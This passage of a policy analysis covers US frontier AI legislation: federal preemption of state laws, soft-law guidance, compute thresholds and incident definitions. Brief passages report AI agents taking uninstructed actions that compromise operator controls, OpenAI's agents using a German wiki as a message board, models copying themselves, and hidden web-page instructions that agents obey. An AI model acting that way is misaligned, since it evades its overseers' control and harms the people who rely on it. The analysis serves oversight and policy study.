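In other respects the bill is weaker than California's law. Its ban on false statements to the public covers only the transparency report, and only statements the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading. California also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk that a company makes elsewhere. The bill does penalise false information in the registration that large developers file with the government, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports that very large developers send the government after each assessment. The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the July bill has no section on them.

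### What preemption would do to Illinois's audits

Preemption means a federal law overrides state law. A federal floor overrides only weaker state rules, while a ceiling also overrides stronger ones. How a federal law would affect Illinois, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, depends on whether Congress chooses a floor or a ceiling and on what the law contains.

If Congress passed a disclosure law that required no audits and barred states from going further anywhere on the subject, Illinois would lose its audit requirement with no federal replacement. If the law set only a minimum, the requirement would survive. People in other states would also benefit, since an audit of a developer's safeguards is useful wherever the developer's customers live.

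Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law the clause is meant to override. Illinois would lose its audits, but the largest developers would face federal assessments twice a year, which would also examine whether their safeguards were adequate.

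Some frontier developers could avoid audits if the bill set a ceiling on state requirements. For example, a developer with annual revenue of $600 million that has spent $900 million on AI over three years is large under the state laws but not under the bill, so no law would require it to be audited. If the bill set a floor instead, Illinois could probably still require an audit. Illinois could also tighten its own audits if the federal assessors turned out to be lenient.

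The bill would also stop states from imposing new reporting duties on anyone who builds an AI model, even though its own incident-reporting requirement covers only frontier developers. A state could not, for example, require the developer of a small, specialised biology model to report a safety failure unless a more general law applied.

States could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's unfair competition and public nuisance claims against OpenAI could probably continue. States would also keep their powers to protect children and to regulate how businesses use AI.

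### The November rewrite

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum rather than a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. Ten days later, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting. The revision would add disclosure and audit duties that cover recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does most of the work of developing its own successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

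If the federal law is a floor, someone must decide which law is more protective. Illinois's audits would be less frequent than the federal assessments of the largest developers, but they might cover companies that the federal law missed. A judge who compared the two laws as a whole might reach a different answer from one who compared them company by company. Unless the final text specifies how to compare them, developers and states will probably argue about it in court.

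Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. The Democrats who won both chambers in November will be more receptive to a federal floor, but they hold only 56 Senate seats, so they will need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and even more of them to override a veto.

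### Cost, uniformity and China

The administration wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the administration's March 2026 legislative framework asks Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" or work against a national strategy of "global AI dominance". It also opposes a new federal body to regulate AI.

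The best argument for uniformity is that a frontier model is a single product that people use in every state. If ten states each required their own audit, the few qualified specialists would spend time repeating the same work. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, made a similar case in a statement from Jay Obernolte's office that contrasts uniform safety standards with a fifty-state patchwork.

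The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, whereas only three states have comprehensive frontier safety laws, and these apply to a handful of companies. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what SB 53 or Illinois's audits cost.

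At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also worried about inconsistent definitions of AI products. These are real problems, but the FRONTIER Act would not resolve his main example because it leaves child protection to the states. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a company can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest.

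The argument about China is that state rules could slow American developers while their Chinese rivals carry on. This is a serious objection to rules that delay a release or stop a training run, but a weaker one to a duty to publish documents, because most of the leading American developers already write them, and both the state laws and the federal bill let companies redact trade secrets.

### Why states want to keep their own laws

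State officials point out that they acted while Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide Congress. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes broad preemption. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of a temporary freeze like the one in the June draft. His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, because its ban has no expiry date.

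He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June draft. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia have also resisted a federal override, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Some conservatives agree. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

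Trahan's office defended the June draft by saying it would turn the leading state rules into national ones, giving legal protection to people in the 47 states without such laws (Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, replied that the draft takes the existing floor of state law and "turns it into a federal ceiling". He warned that states could then no longer respond to new harms (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

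Both points are right, and a federal floor would address both, though companies might still face several sets of rules. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, suggested at the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. States would then have less reason to add their own.

### Developers that ask for regulation

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review each developer. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation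 and incident reporting.

This is a considerable change from Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which relied on self-certification and gave developers 30 days to correct a violation.

Critics of regulation suspect that established companies support it because it burdens newer competitors, a danger that Easterbrook and Fischel saw in securities law. Obernolte replies that the FRONTIER Act concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports. Most start-ups will never train a model with 10^26 operations, and those that do need only produce a transparency report and incident reports until they reach the next tier. The framework behind Anthropic's draft likewise covers only companies with annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI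 research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts.

The thresholds resolve most of the objection about small firms, but large developers could still gain more from preemption than they lose from the new duties. A company that already publishes a framework and system cards would need to change little to meet a federal requirement to do so, and a federal ceiling would free it from stricter state laws in future. Its support for federal rules is more convincing if it would also accept a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules.

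### The power to stop a model

Other critics think disclosure is not enough. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several rival bills. One from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Another from Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to be able to shut down their systems.

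These critics' best argument is that a dangerous model could be in use before any outsider had judged it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, and the assessors may report only twice a year. If the developer had published the model's weights for anyone to download, a later order could not recall the copies.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison. The bill would also make such orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds.

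Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt the model. This would make it harder for an administration to use the power against a company it disliked. The FRONTIER Act offers less protection against such misuse, since courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. But a court hearing takes time, and there might not be much if a model is already copying itself or attacking a power grid.

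Both procedures depend on disclosure. The FRONTIER Act gives a licensed assessor 72 hours to alert the Secretary after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's draft sets the same deadline for evaluators. Without such reports, the government might not learn that a model was dangerous until it had caused harm.

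## Whether guidance or law can keep up with AI capabilities

Any disclosure law that Congress passes in 2027 will probably draw on bills from 2026, and by then developers will have replaced the models the sponsors had in mind. Supporters of guidance and voluntary codes argue that these can keep up with AI better than statutes can. That would require quick revision, but companies would also have to act on each new version promptly and keep following it once doing so becomes expensive.

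### The case for soft law

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, blamed it on gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts, which leave some problems under obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight.

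In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) argued that AI develops faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow, that it cuts across industries and agencies, and that governments competing with other countries are reluctant to impede it. He therefore expected soft law to fill most of the gap. It can be revised without formal rulemaking, tried in several forms at once and applied across borders. He also acknowledged that careless companies do not comply even when careful ones do, and that the wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance.

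Part of this argument is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. Marchant was writing about problems ranging from biased algorithms to unemployment, which no single agency could oversee, whereas a frontier disclosure law covers a handful of companies and one kind of product.

More specific laws also tend to become outdated faster. A law that required one particular biology test would be out of date once every new model passed it. SB 53 instead requires large developers to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they make under their own frameworks. That duty will still make sense when the tests change, but it lets developers choose the tests.

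### A survey of 634 programmes

In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez report finding 634 AI soft-law programmes that governments, companies and other bodies published between 2001 and 2019. About 90% were published in the last three years. The public sector created 36%. Only about 30% of all the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them.

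Even that 30% includes some mild measures, because Gutierrez and Marchant's *Soft law 2.0* counts staff training, internal committees and budgets as mechanisms, alongside verification by outsiders. It classifies 79% of the programmes as principles, recommendations or strategies. Only 16 programmes were certification or similar voluntary schemes, and 12 were voluntary moratoriums or bans.

The survey shows how people write soft law, but not whether companies follow it. Some programmes may have had enforcement mechanisms that they did not publicise, and those that were published may not work in practice. The survey also ends before companies published the first frontier safety frameworks, but the later White House and Seoul commitments had no penalties either, so the pattern seems to have continued.

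In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant wrote that soft law works better when it seems legitimate and someone can enforce it indirectly. Leading journals, for example, require stem cell researchers to show that they followed agreed standards. He also conceded that AI guidelines are harder to apply when they would hurt a company's profits. This seriously limits soft law as a response to catastrophic risk, because the most important safeguards may delay a product or stop its release.

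Marchant suggested that insurers could require good risk management as a condition of cover, as some did for nanotechnology. That could work for ordinary accidents but is less promising for catastrophes, which may be too large to insure.

### How NIST has revised its guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the best-known American guidance on AI risk, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). It is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. NIST intended it to be a "living document" and promised to review it regularly.

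NIST has been fairly slow to revise its AI Risk Management Framework. It published the framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI 18 months later, in July 2024, according to the framework's web page. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. More than a year later, NIST was still working on the revision.

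Other organisations have built on the framework. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a version for financial companies, with 230 specific controls, that a partnership led by the Treasury finished in February 2026. More than 100 financial institutions took part. This version is voluntary, and their participation does not show how many companies follow it or whether it has prevented any harm.

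NIST's most relevant guidance for frontier developers is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026 with the NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The three agencies use "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order told them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, including limiting what agents can reach, testing the monitors and verifying containment before restarting agents after an incident.

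Companies should also tell the people affected, the government and the public. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the document calls for sharing details with the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. The phrase "where appropriate" gives companies wide discretion to withhold details.

### How long each instrument took

The table compares six instruments. For a rule or law, "Start" means the first formal proposal. For the others, it means the event that prompted the work, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

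| Instrument | Start | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC cyber rule (binding) | Proposed March 2022 | December 2023 | 21 |
| NIST's incident practices (voluntary) | White House recommendation, July 2025 | October 2026 | 15 |
| SB 53 (binding) | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, supporting a binding duty) | Drafting began September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 |
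| Anthropic's scaling policy (voluntary) | Previous version | Next version | About 4, on average |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework (voluntary) | Wiki posts became public, early September 2026 | 16 September 2026 | Less than 1 |

The companies were much faster than anyone else because they needed nobody's agreement. Binding law was sometimes faster than official guidance. California passed SB 53 and brought it into effect in less time than three federal agencies took to publish ten voluntary practices. Soft law that many parties must agree on can take years. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* notes that the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. NIST's general guide to handling computer security incidents dates from 2004, and a timeline in Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, shows revisions only in 2012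 and 2025.

Two of the figures for binding rules make lawmaking look faster than it was. California had already spent much of 2024 on SB 1047, and SB 53 took effect 15 months after the governor vetoed that bill. The EU could write its Code quickly because the AI Act already existed. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, more than four years before the duties on general-purpose models began and more than five before it could enforce them. The original proposal had no rules for such models, but legislators added them during the negotiations, so a slow process can still take in new developments before it ends.

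The table also does not show how long companies took to comply. Some Seoul signatories still had no safety framework long after their deadline, whereas many researchers registered their clinical trials within months after leading medical journals required it. Laws do not guarantee quick compliance either, since many trial results required by law are overdue. Adoption seems to depend more on what a company loses by ignoring a rule than on whether the rule is a law.

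### How fast capabilities grow

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure. The average doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

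If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in the 12 months that SB 53 took and nearly fortyfold in the 21 months that the SEC's rule took. At the slower pace, it grows about threefold and eightfold. Estimates of the longest horizons have become less certain, because METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An eightfold increase in the horizon also does not make a model eight times as dangerous.

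OpenAI's danger levels give a rougher measure. The company warned that Astra might be "critical" only six months after its first "High" rating in cybersecurity. Both decisions were precautionary, and OpenAI defined the levels itself, but the timing suggests that a model can move from one level of concern to the next between two annual reviews.

A duty to publish need not become obsolete as AI capabilities advance. SB 53 required a transparency report for Astra even though legislators had voted for the law a year earlier. The law's definitions of which models and events it covers are the parts most likely to become outdated.

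### Does the compute threshold age?

The threshold of 10^26 operations is based on the assumption that dangerous models take a great deal of computation to train. Bommasani and colleagues describe several trends that weaken this assumption. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. Developers also improve answers by letting a finished model compute for longer, which does not count towards training. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which makes it unclear how much of the large model's computation to count.

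Suppose the computation needed to train an equally capable model halves each year. A model that requires 10^26 operations in 2026 would require about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. A newcomer could then train it without becoming a frontier developer under SB 53, although the model would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. By 2030 it would fall below both thresholds.

The computation threshold would probably still cover the leading developers, because they keep increasing the computation they use. But it would miss companies that later reach the same dangerous abilities with less computation. If computing power also became much cheaper, the law could start to cover many models that are no longer close to the frontier. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to exclude those models, but they would then miss even more of the dangerous models that use less computation, so no single threshold would solve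 both problems.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter, with closer scrutiny for the models it catches. They also see promise in thresholds based on test results or on a model's effects in use, though it is unclear which tests are trustworthy enough. If companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may decide that it does not, as happened with an earlier AI policy in New York.

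The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the regulator can also consider a model's test results, size or reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a dangerous model below the threshold. This design is better than a compute threshold alone, provided that someone tests smaller models and notices the dangerous ones.

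### Fixed lists of incidents

California's four categories of critical safety incident are already becoming outdated. Legislators chose them before the agent incidents of 2026, most of which injured nobody. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI systems that fully automate AI research.

The October guidance fits the recent incidents much better. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures, so an incident can count even if nobody is hurt. It also covers near misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as events that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The use of a German wiki as a message board by OpenAI's agents would probably have met one of these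 definitions.

The guidance also has a gap. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as a control incident. This exclusion makes sense for studying agents that depart from their orders by themselves, but the damage to a victim could be the same either way. A more basic weakness is that reporting to NIST and NSA is voluntary, so companies can ignore the definitions.

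Legislators could put similar definitions into law. Bommasani and colleagues note that California has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of information as evidence of new threats appeared. A fixed list can therefore keep up if the legislature amends it often enough.

### Laws that leave room for change

SB 53 avoids becoming outdated mainly by requiring large developers to write and follow their own frameworks. The law fixes the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer can change the thresholds, tests and safeguards whenever it likes. It can add a test for a new danger within days, without waiting for a vote, but it can also remove a test that has become inconvenient.

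This design allows guidance to become binding. Under SB 53, developers must explain how they incorporate industry standards, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to align their frameworks with NIST's supplement on generative AI or an international standard. If a large developer wrote the October practices into its framework as firm commitments, California could fine it for breaking them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to say only that it "considers" the practices.

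A developer subject to annual review must reconsider its framework every year but need not change it. Annual reviews may also be too infrequent if models can cross a danger level in six months. The law could require additional reviews after certain events, such as a serious incident or the discovery that a model has reached a new danger level.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and allows it to recommend updates, according to National Law Review. The definitions stay the same until the Legislature changes them. If the department recommended a lower compute threshold in January 2027 and the Legislature moved as fast as it did on SB 53, the change would take effect in January 2028. The Legislature could also do nothing, but the recommendation would still be useful because legislators could no longer claim to be unaware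 of the problem.

**Delegated rules** let an agency change the details without a new statute, within the purpose and limits set by the existing one. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to amend the compute threshold this way. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies could have the power to add new kinds of reportable incident.

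Delegation fails when the agency is slow, hostile to the law or unsure of its authority. The overdue regulation on cyber incident reports and the SEC's stalled climate rule are examples. A legislature can reduce these risks if the statute includes rules that apply until the agency replaces them and states clearly what the agency may change.

A **sunset clause** makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The text stays fixed until then, but legislators have to reconsider it by that date. This guards against obsolete rules, but a useful law can lapse if the legislature doesn't act in time. In the autumn of 2025, Congress let a law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats lapse for several weeks, although it had wide support.

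A sunset clause favours whoever benefits when the legislature does nothing. Developers can stop publishing once a disclosure duty expires, while states regain their powers once a ban on state laws expires, as the ban in the June draft of the federal bill would have done after three years. Because Congress often fails to agree on AI, an expiry date would be safer on the ban than on the duty.

### Is flexible guidance easier to weaken?

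Critics of soft law reply that whoever can update guidance quickly can also weaken it quickly. For example, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its company policy by publishing a new version, which no outsider had to approve.

The evidence from NIST is less clear. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of NIST's AI Safety Institute in 2025, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium advising NIST later dropped the word too. A new government can redirect the agency's work. But the deletions the White House ordered in 2025 do not concern catastrophic risk, and the renamed institute later helped write detailed guidance on agents that escape control. NIST plans further work, including an update of its general incident guide, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

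Governments can also weaken binding law, as Colorado did with its AI law and the SEC with its climate rule. Guidance that costs companies little, like the SEC's guidance on climate, may last for decades because nobody has a reason to attack it. But if following it becomes expensive, a company can stop without permission or a repeal.

Courts and business partners might give the October practices more lasting influence. National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and that they will appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. The prediction comes from lawyers who advise companies, and no court has yet confirmed it. The practices would also be of limited use in California's case over the Hugging Face attack, because the agencies published them three months after the attack.

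The law could make frameworks harder to weaken while keeping most of the flexibility. SB 53 apparently lets a developer adopt a weaker framework before announcing it. A better rule would let developers strengthen their safeguards at once but require them to announce any weakening in advance, for example 60 days before it took effect. Employees, journalists and regulators could then object before the company released its next model. The notice period would sometimes delay a sensible change, such as dropping a test that no longer measures anything, so a regulator would need the power to waive the requirement.
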